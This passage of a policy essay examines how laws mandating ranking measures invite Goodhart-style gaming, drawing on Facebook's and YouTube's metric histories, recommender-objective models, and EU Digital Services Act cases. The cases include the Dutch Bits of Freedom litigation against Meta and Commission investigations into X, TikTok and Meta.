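A law that told platforms to rank for agreement, accuracy or civility would need a measure of that aim, and companies would then try to raise it. Goodhart's law predicts that this would make the measure less reliable. Regulators pick a measure because it has tracked something they care about, but it did so when nobody had much reason to push it up. Once a fine or a place in the feed depends on it, a platform may raise it at the expense of whatever it leaves out, and people may learn to raise it without advancing the aim.

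### What the measure leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled mathematically what happens when an objective is incomplete. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world but can include only J of them in a machine's objective, where J is smaller than L. The attributes share limited resources, so at some point one can grow only if another shrinks. The machine keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its objective.

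Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could still cut it a little and use the freed resources on one that the objective includes.

That need not be a disaster, since the person may care little about what she left out. A second theorem gives two conditions for disaster. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. This typically holds when each attribute brings less benefit, or is harder to increase, the more of it there already is. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall very low. When both conditions hold, the machine drives total value below any level the person names, whichever attributes she put in the objective.

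Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose total value is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The system starts from something like a chronological feed, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Its designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The figures below are chosen for easy arithmetic, on the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

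| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective rises throughout, but total value peaks in the middle and ends below where it began, so a trial that ended at the peak would have looked like a success. The last step is the most wasteful, because it adds 1% to the objective and eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being.

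Suppose a law now makes the company add diversity to the objective. At the new maximum, each of the three measured attributes is 5.77, for a total of 17.3. The law has helped, but well-being, the one attribute still left out of the objective, is still 0.

One remedy is to protect the attributes that the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version holds them constant. A looser rule that stopped diversity and well-being from falling below 4 would give a total of about 19.7, close to the best possible 20. But someone has to monitor these attributes, which the designers left out because they could not measure them.

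The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always contains the attributes where a small increase would do the most good. In the example, these are at first revenue and engagement quality, so the designers chose well but kept their objective too long. Revision is sure to help only if the machine changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision, wastes no resources and cannot obstruct the person revising its objective. A legislature may take years to amend a measure, whereas X's owner spoke of changing the algorithm every day or two. A law that sets a procedure for revising measures therefore fits the model better than a law that prescribes a fixed measure.

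The model's assumption that the machine pushes its objective to the limit is pessimistic, since in practice users can leave and staff watch other figures. But the model also assumes that the objective correctly measures the attributes it includes, which is optimistic, as Facebook's experience shows.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the aim of its feed, though no law required it to. Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour posts that start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he was changing the goal he gave product teams from relevant content to "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

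The company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook turned "meaningful" into a points system. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment or message earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

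Arguments produce comments at least as readily as friendly conversations do. That autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while posts about self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people say, drew 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with one another about race. Even at 15 points each, the rate Facebook gave single-character comments, they would have counted as much as 240,000 likes.

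By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But Facebook's researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices more prominent, and that misinformation and violent content were far too common among reshared posts.

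Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to its new algorithm. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% as a result. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. These accounts support Ovadya's argument that a ranking changes what people write, and unlike the evidence from Community Notes, they concern posts in a feed. However, they are the parties' own explanations, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its tone.

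*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of news organisations' posts in six countries, found that negative news on Facebook, especially about politics, attracted less engagement than other news. Hostility to opponents may matter more for engagement than a negative tone. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, cite an analysis of Facebook and Twitter posts in which words about the other political side predicted sharing almost five times as strongly as negative words did.

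### What Facebook reversed

In spring 2020 Facebook stopped giving civic and health posts extra credit for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff wanted to extend the change to other posts to reduce false and divisive content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, a measure he had presented two years earlier as a way to improve people's well-being and was now protecting from a change with a similar aim.

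Facebook corrected its emoji weights even more slowly. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the company made each reaction, including the angry face, worth five likes in 2017. It cut the weight of all reactions to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and in September of that year it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

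Some commentators thought the press had exaggerated this episode. Reason (2021) pointed out that Facebook had weighted "love" the same as "angry", and that people used "love" about 25 times as often. Facebook therefore rewarded affection far more than anger overall. But the weight on "angry" still lifted posts that made people angry above similar posts that did not, and Facebook's own results suggest that removing this advantage helped.

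The same documents show a problem for any law requiring platforms to demote harmful posts. Facebook demoted a post by cutting its score, for example by half. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, so the post stays at the top. A company could apply the required demotion to every harmful post and still show the worst ones first.

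*The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Facebook had temporarily given more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers around the US election. Mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages became less so. The boost showed that a platform can quickly favour better sources when it wants to, but Facebook later withdrew it. Facebook's ordinary ranking already limited the reach of some untrustworthy sources. Cunningham and colleagues note that when academics gave users a chronological feed during that election, the share of views going to such sources rose by 70% on Facebook.

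From 2021 Facebook reduced the prominence of political content, partly by ignoring predicted comments and shares when ranking it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed 5.2 million posts from 40 US news organisations and found that changes to the feed substantially reduced the attention those posts received. Low-quality outlets had historically drawn more reactions than high-quality ones, but the gap was narrowing until Facebook ended the policy in January 2025. A legal duty could have prevented Facebook from ending it, but might also have locked in a crude remedy that hurt good journalism too.

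### YouTube's three measures

YouTube has replaced its main measure more than once. Until 2012, it recommended videos largely by how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to judging a television programme by how many people briefly flipped to its channel. When YouTube switched to watch time, views immediately fell by 20%. According to Business Insider, one man phoned the company and said he had quit his job to make misleading videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

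Creators began to adapt to the new measure within months. In a 2012 post on watch time, YouTube said that some were shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. It warned that either tactic might backfire, because the system measured how a video contributed to a whole viewing session.

Viewers can also regret a long session. YouTube therefore added a measure it calls "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers give four or five stars in a survey. Few people answer, so a model predicts how everyone else would have rated each video. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, YouTube explained that staff keep some of the survey answers out of the model's training and use them to check its predictions.

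Viewers can be satisfied with inaccurate videos. YouTube gave the example of people who are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it added ratings by trained human evaluators, which a model extends to other videos. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories that do not quite break its rules. YouTube reports that people in the United States then spent 70% less time on borderline videos it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. That figure depends on YouTube's own definition of "borderline".

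YouTube still doesn't claim to have found the right measure. In a September 2026 interview summarised by PPC Land, a marketing news site, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He gave the example of someone who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. He also said that the weight of each signal varies between people, between devices and from one moment to the next. There is therefore no single weight for watch time that a law could fix.

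### Asking people what they want

If people click on things they do not value, a law could require platforms to rank by what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested such a ranking on a small scale in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed of each of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed, and asked the participants questions about every tweet.

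The political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, and participants wanted them less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one.

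However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A platform that ranked this way could truthfully report happier users and less hostility while continuing to encourage people's contempt for their opponents. The measure captured what each reader enjoyed but not how the tweets affected their view of other people, much as the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example left out well-being.

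Many tweets had the same score. When Milli and colleagues made a small addition, breaking these ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far less hostility towards the other side and no longer increased exposure to the user's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by engagement ranking, whereas a platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side.

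### Writing for the classifier

The rankers that Stray and colleagues tested used AI models to judge text, and a law on civility would probably have to rely on similar classifiers. Unlike the trials, a platform-wide rule would give every politician and publisher a reason to write text that the classifier scores well.

An author might have to change little to raise a post's score. Post E, the moving story with insults in it, scored 0.15, below the plain question's 0.30. Suppose replacing the insults with polite contempt lowered the manipulative average from 0.5 to 0.2 and the toxic average from 0.4 to 0.1, while the constructive average stayed at 0.6. The score would rise to 0.6 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.45, and the post would move to the top with its message intact. If a transparency rule made the classifier public, an author could ask a language model for twenty versions and post the one that scored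 best.

Some of this adaptation would be welcome, since debate is better without insults. The closest real case, the AI programs that write for Community Notes, is also fairly encouraging. Their political notes passed the bridging rule nearly three times as often as notes written by people. But human raters on both sides had to accept those notes and could check the sources. A civility classifier scores only the wording, so it would not catch polite falsehoods, which are easy to write.

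### How to keep a measure honest

Supporters of mandated aims can reply that people already game engagement. Before Facebook changed the rule, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native Americans. They mainly reposted other people's successful content. Ziv Epstein, who led the Stanford study of X, told Stanford University (2026) that platforms treat engagement as if it equalled values. If the law leaves ranking alone, platforms still optimise a flawed measure of their own choosing.

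Platforms' own experience suggests some safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues drew their findings from a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and supported them where they could with public evidence and leaked documents. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. A survey of random users is harder to game than likes or reports, because creators cannot choose who answers it. Platforms that let user reports affect ranking have had to limit their influence, because people file reports to hurt rivals.

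Surveys also have weaknesses. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. At that level, a post with a predicted rating two standard deviations above average will have a real rating only 0.4 standard deviations above, on average. The wording of a question also affects the result, and companies can try out questions until they find one that suits them. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a way to justify a controversial demotion with an innocuous question, but a company could also use it to make a bad feed look popular. If a law relies on surveys, someone other than the company should write the questions.

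The length of a test can matter as much as the measure. Facebook removed some of its quality signals, such as its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these people were more active than other users, with about 0.4% more views of posts. After two years they were less active. YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Platforms usually test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it.

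These results support the long holdout experiments that Moehring and colleagues want to make compulsory. However, creators write for the whole platform, so people with the frozen feed see posts from the same authors as everyone else. If a new ranking leads parties to post more attacks, both groups see more attacks, and the comparison misses the harm. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between those with its new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. The survey could have found the same result if the new ranking had made the platform worse for both groups. To detect such a change, a regulator would also have to track what people post over time.

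Broad outcomes such as polarisation and well-being are hard to fake, but ranking changes typically shift them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 39,000 for an effect of 0.02. Large platforms can run experiments of this size, but small platforms and outside researchers often cannot.

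The table orders the main candidates from most to least fragile.

| Mandated measure | Cheapest way to raise it without the benefit |
|---|---|
| Count of one action, such as comments | Start arguments or post empty comments |
| Automated score for civility or quality | Reword the same message until it passes |
| Predicted survey answers | Pick a flattering question, or please users with attacks on their opponents |
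| Approval from groups that usually disagree | Fake accounts, or posts about pets |
| Views of a narrowly defined harm, in a sample drawn by outsiders | Keep just outside the definition |
| Long holdout, with surveys that outsiders write and keep out of the ranking model | Neglect the frozen feed |

The measures at the top go straight into the ranking formula, so the software searches for high-scoring items every time someone opens the app, and creators soon learn what scores well. A holdout is used only to evaluate the feed afterwards. A company can still choose its updates with the holdout result in mind, but it has far fewer chances to exploit a flaw in the measure.

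Narrow measures of harm hold up fairly well under optimisation because outsiders can define and count the harms. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", and participants thought it much easier to protect teenagers from unwanted contact with strangers than to improve general well-being. But a narrow measure leaves out nearly everything else people value in a feed. A law built on such measures would need several, and a regulator with the power to replace any that stop working.

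## Has the right to a feed without profiling changed anything?

A legislature that has no measure it trusts for rankings to optimise can leave the ranking alone and let users opt out of it. The EU did this in the Digital Services Act, which since August 2023 has required the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Dutch courts have heard a case against Meta under this rule.

### Three duties

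Article 27 applies to online platforms generally and requires them to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to reach the control easily and change their choice at any time. The DSA Observatory, a research project on the Act, sets out this second requirement in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*.

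The law firm Freshfields reads the article as requiring neither a full list of parameters nor their weights. If that is right, users can learn little from the explanation about the order of their feed. Suppose a platform ranks the earlier posts A and B and says truthfully that replies count most, then quality, then likes. If a reply is worth 27 likes and the quality weight is 1.5, A ranks first. Lowering the quality weight to 1.2 puts B first, by 1.65 to 1.60, without making the explanation false.

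Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies only to very large platforms and search engines. They must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system, so a platform with separate systems for its main feed and its short videos needs an option for each.

The article rules out profiling but not ranking by engagement. TikTok responded in August 2023 with a feed of popular videos from the user's area and around the world, according to Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*. Such a feed could use the same weighted sum as a profiled one, using the average user's probability of a like or share instead of the individual's. Meta already had chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram and extended the option to Stories and to its short videos, called Reels.

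Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to Prighter's copy of the text, the ban excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already cover. The European Commission may issue guidelines on particular practices, such as giving some choices more prominence than others.

None of the three articles specifies what the default feed must optimise for, so a platform can comply with all of them and still maximise predicted engagement for everyone who does not switch.

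### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A platform can offer a feed without profiling and still discourage people from using it. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid its non-profiled feed behind a logo, and that people who switched lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. Meta also returned them to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and three other organisations filed a complaint with the Irish regulator, which oversees Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. In the complaint, published by the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), they objected that users could not make the non-profiled feed their default.

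In September Bits of Freedom also took Meta to court in Amsterdam. It used an urgent procedure because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October. On 2 October 2025 the District Court ruled largely in favour of Bits of Freedom and gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users. Meta had to preserve a user's choice of feed when they moved around the app or closed and reopened it. It also had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of both services and on the home page of Instagram's Android app.

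The court reasoned that someone who chooses a non-profiled feed does so deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app is not a decision to reverse that choice. It held that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and is a dark pattern, a manipulative design that Article 25 prohibits (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*).

Meta replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should lapse after the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent. The election was 27 days away. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to change anything. He infers that the company did not intend to comply. Lawyers often make inconsistent arguments, so this is weak evidence of intent, but Meta's estimate did prove far too long.

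On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the order until the end of the year, so the case changed nothing for the election that had made it urgent. Meta told the court that it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though Bits of Freedom dates them to 1 January. About 4% of users were to keep the old interface until mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

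On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The daily penalty stayed at €100,000, so Meta would now reach the maximum after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. On Chapman's estimate of Meta's revenue, the company earns €100,000 in about 15 seconds and €10 million in less than half an hour. A penalty of this size could hardly have forced Meta to give up a profitable feature. Meta may have complied because it did not want to defy a court openly, or because it expected few people to use the switch.

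The appeal judgment settles less than some campaigners suggest. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by the four organisations behind the Irish complaint, presents it as confirmation that Meta's conduct broke the law. But Meta had withdrawn its challenge to that finding before the hearing, saying it would contest the point in separate, full proceedings. The judges mainly considered whether the case was urgent and how high the penalty should be, and they referred to "(alleged)" unlawful conduct. They also accepted that a small downward arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app showed clearly enough that other options existed.

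Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri notes that a ruling in Meta's favour could bring the old interface back.

Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed the orders. According to its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026), Meta released the changes in phases and showed different groups different versions to see which worked best, so testers who saw an unexpected screen could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply. With help from users, lawyers and technical experts, the organisation concluded that Meta now seemed to meet all the orders, though the two were still discussing whether Meta had done so on time. A switch is one of the most visible things a rule can require, so checking a ranking objective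 will take far more work.

### The Irish investigations

The Dutch order applies only in the Netherlands, and according to EDRi, Meta changed its apps only there. A decision by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could have effect throughout the EU. On 5 May 2026, thirteen months after the complaint, the regulator announced two investigations into Meta (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*). It is examining whether users can easily reach and change their choice of feed (Article 27) and whether the interfaces manipulate them away from the non-profiled feed (Article 25). Neither investigation formally covers Article 38, because only the Commission can enforce the duties that apply solely to the largest services.

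The possible fine, up to 6% of turnover, is much larger than the Dutch penalty. Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, puts it at up to $12 billion for each violation. She notes that the first penalty decision under the Act, against X in December 2025, came about two years after the Commission began looking into the company. She suggests the Meta investigations will take two to three years, which would mean a decision in 2028 or 2029. By contrast, the Dutch lawsuit changed the apps in about four months.

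Meta had said that the Dutch case was a matter for the Commission and European-level regulators, not national courts. When the Irish regulator acted, Meta went to the Irish High Court to stop it. Western People's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* reports that in July 2026 a judge gave the company permission to bring two challenges. Meta argues, among other things, that the regulator opened its investigations into the wrong company, the American parent Meta Platforms Inc., when its Irish subsidiary is the sole provider of Facebook and Instagram in the EU.

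Elon Musk and X Holdings made a similar argument against an Irish investigation into how X handles complaints, and lost in November 2026. The court lifted the stay on the investigation but left them free to raise the same issues in court if the investigation goes against them, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk's 'lead' challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) quotes the judge describing the ruling as "a form of lead judgment" that will allow shorter judgments in other cases. It is not clear whether those cases include Meta's. At the start of December, Meta's challenges still appeared to be undecided, and the regulator had announced no finding against the company on its feeds.

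Companies other than Meta have faced such complaints too. In *Investigation*, a study of manipulative design on six platforms, the DSA Observatory found limited access to non-profiled feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. EDRi (2026) has filed a complaint that YouTube makes its non-profiled option counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

### How many people switch

Making the option easy to find changes what people see only if they use it, and a figure for how many Europeans do so is hard to find. The Court of Appeal's judgment and the Irish regulator's announcement contain none, and Fabbri, who has studied the case closely, ends by asking whether people will use the control at all. The platforms can count their users' choices, and the risk reports and audits that the largest must publish may include a figure. The Commission seems not to have had a good one two years after the duty began.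 Fabbri reports that in August 2025 it advertised for outside experts to help it understand, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

The available clues about uptake differ. Only a few per cent of users ever try most recommender controls, but a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's chronological feed. X showed that feed as a tab at the top of the screen, which may explain part of the difference. The participants were paid volunteers in the United States, so the one-quarter figure may not hold for Facebook or Instagram in Europe.

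The Dutch order may have increased use of the chronological feed even if no more people wanted it. Suppose 5 in every 100 users want a chronological feed, and everyone opens the app ten times a day. If the app returns to the profiled feed each time it opens, and these five people switch only twice a day, 1% of visits use the chronological feed. If it remembers their choice, 5% do. That is a gain for those five people, but 95% of visits still use the profiled feed.

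Meta could replace these invented numbers with real ones. For about ten weeks, it kept roughly 4% of Dutch users on the old interface while the rest had the new one. Comparing how often the two groups used the non-profiled feed would show how much difference an easy, lasting choice makes. Even with only one million Dutch users, the smaller group would have 40,000 people, enough to detect quite small effects. The comparison would be less reliable if the technical problems had affected particular phones, because the owners of those phones may differ from other users. In that case, Meta could compare the Netherlands with neighbouring countries that still had the old interface. A regulator could ask for both comparisons without telling Meta how to rank posts.

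### Lost functions and defaults

Some people may try the alternative and give up because it is a worse product. In an interview with Civitates, a fund that supports civil society groups, Bits of Freedom said that users lost essential functions each time they switched. The Dutch courts did not decide whether removing those functions was lawful, because Bits of Freedom had not based a claim on it. A company can therefore still make the alternative inconvenient. Someone who loses quick access to messages when she switches may return to the profiled feed to talk to her friends, rather than because she prefers its recommendations.

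The ranking can also put people off. Dutch users who switch see posts in chronological order from the accounts they follow. This suits people who want news of friends, but those who follow few accounts will soon run out of posts, and those who joined to discover new musicians will find few. TikTok's feed of popular videos includes plenty of strangers, but the videos are not chosen to match the user's interests. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between today's default feeds and non-personalised ones "a false choice", because people might pick neither if they had a wider range.

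Even a good alternative starts at a disadvantage if people have to look for it. In the Dutch case, the court let each user set a lasting preference for the chronological feed. Headlines described this as a right to make that feed one's default, but the court did not change the default in the other sense, the feed people get if they do nothing. That starting feed is likely to matter more.

Suppose 80 in every 100 people never touch the setting. Of the 20 who choose for themselves, 5 pick the non-profiled feed. Suppose people with that feed see half as many posts of some kind, such as recommendations from strangers. Average exposure to those posts then falls by half the share of people who have the non-profiled feed.

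| Starting point | Users with the non-profiled feed | Fall in average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Profiled feed | 5% | 2.5% |
| Non-profiled feed | 85% | 42.5% |
| No default: everyone must choose, and the 80 choose as the 20 do | 25% | 12.5% |

People's preferences are the same in all three rows. The difference comes from what happens to the 80 who do nothing, so the company has good reason to defend its default feed even while it gives everyone a choice.

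It is uncertain how many people would keep the feed they were given. Some of the participants who were already using the algorithmic feed when they joined the X experiment must have preferred it, and others must never have thought about it. To separate the two, a platform could randomly assign new users to one feed or the other, make switching equally easy in both directions and count how many had switched after six months. The default would explain people's use of the algorithmic feed if most users kept whichever feed they started with, and preference would explain it if most of those who started with the chronological feed switched. The platform would also have to count people who left the app instead of changing the setting, as the fall in use among Meta's chronological-feed users suggests some might.

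### Freedom to leave

The best argument for the duty is that it gives people control without making the state choose values. The Dutch courts based the right on users' freedom to gather information, which the Court of Appeal treated as part of freedom of expression. Free speech therefore supports this rule, though sceptics cite it against rules about ranking. If someone tilts the profiled feed towards one party, users can switch to the other feed and still keep in touch with their friends on the platform.

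On this view, low use doesn't prove that the right has failed. Someone who wants to stop watching videos about dieting benefits from being able to turn off profiling even if almost nobody else does, and people who keep it on know they could turn it off. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) refers to "unprecedented control" over how people spend their attention. That is a reasonable description for Dutch users who want a chronological feed and were tired of having to choose it every day.

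The argument does not extend easily to the default feed. A law that made the chronological feed the default would affect many people who had not asked for it, so the state would again be choosing for them. A screen that made everyone choose once would fit the principle better, although someone would still have to decide how to word the options and which to put first.

The objection is that the choice does not change the optimiser. Staff still tune the profiled feed for engagement, and most people probably still use it. The threat of losing users might restrain a company if many people switched, but it can easily ignore a few. Their leaving could even make the feed look better than it is. If 90 users rate the profiled feed 4 out of 5 and 10 rate it 1, the average is 3.7. If those 10 switch, the average among the rest rises to 4.0, and the company can report more satisfied users without changing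 the ranking. It also loses the complaints and "not interested" clicks that the model might have learned from. Ovadya's objection to user choice applies here too, since people who post have little reason to write differently if only a few users switch.

Both sides can be right, because they judge the duty by different standards. In the Netherlands, the duty has made it much easier for people to leave the profiled feed and stay out of it. There is no sign that it has changed what Meta optimises for in the feed that everyone else sees. The Act tries to influence that feed through its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

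## Can risk duties force a change in the ranking itself?

Two articles of the Digital Services Act can apply to a platform's ranking objective, although the Act does not prescribe one. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch anything likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks covered are illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find.

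### From a harm to the formula

Isola (2026) explains how Articles 34 and 35 apply to a feed in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Under Article 34, a company must consider whether and how the design of its recommender system influences each risk. Under Article 35, its countermeasures must be reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the specific risks it has identified.

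Suppose a feed ranks partly by predicted viewing time, and people with eating disorders pause over dieting videos. The model predicts that they will watch more of these videos and ranks them higher. Mental well-being is on the list of risks, so the company has to assess this effect. It might start by adding a link to a helpline. If these users still receive as many dieting videos and feel no better, the link is not effective and the company has to try something else. Once it has run out of measures that leave the ranking alone, it has to change the ranking. The duty has then ruled out an objective without naming it, because the company could not reduce the objective's harm in another way.

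The company can argue that a change is not "proportionate" because it would spoil the feed for millions of people to protect a few thousand, and sometimes the company may be right. To judge the argument, the European Commission needs to know how much harm the change would prevent and what other users would lose, and the company holds most of that information.

A company that breaks either duty risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, the maximum could be about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Act also allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a company defies a decision. For Meta, that would be up to $32.5 million a day, based on Chapman's estimate of its revenue.

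Both penalties depend on worldwide turnover, whereas the company would have to change its feed only in the EU. The earlier worst case for Facebook, a 7% fall in all of Meta's revenue, came to about $45 million a day. If a quarter of that revenue came from the EU, complying would cost about $11 million a day, and the maximum periodic penalty would be almost three times as much. Defying a decision would therefore make little financial sense, but the Commission has to reach one first.

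### Investigations of X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission begins by opening formal proceedings. If it then believes the company has broken the law, it issues preliminary findings, which do not oblige the company to change anything. The company may read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. The company can also end the case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

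The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. On 26 January 2026 it extended the investigation to X's duty to manage the risks of its recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X published its Grok-based ranking system in the same month and has changed the weights several times since, so investigators have to decide which version of the feed they are judging.

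On the same day, the Commission opened a separate case about the Grok chatbot. One issue is whether X should have sent regulators a risk assessment before it built Grok's functions into the platform. The answer could matter for feeds, because replacing a ranking model may also have a critical effect on a platform's risks.

TikTok received the first preliminary findings of the year on 6 February. They concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. The European Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

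On 10 July, the European Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and about how optimising formats such as Reels could lead to compulsive use. Users could easily dismiss its time-management tools. The Commission wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, and a recommender system that was "less engagement-oriented".

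That last phrase only partly specifies how the ranking objective should change. If Meta's formula contained only engagement signals, halving every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged, because the ratios between the weights would stay the same. To make the feed less engagement-oriented, Meta has to give some other signal more weight, and the Commission did not say which. Meta could choose survey answers, ratings of news outlets or a bridging score, and each would produce a different feed.

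The European Commission made a narrower request to TikTok on 24 July, the date given in IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. TikTok lets users aged 16 and 17 publish videos that it may recommend to anyone, and the Commission said it should stop. TikTok could comply by removing those videos from the list of candidates for recommendation, without changing the weights it uses to rank videos.

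### The case against TikTok's main feed

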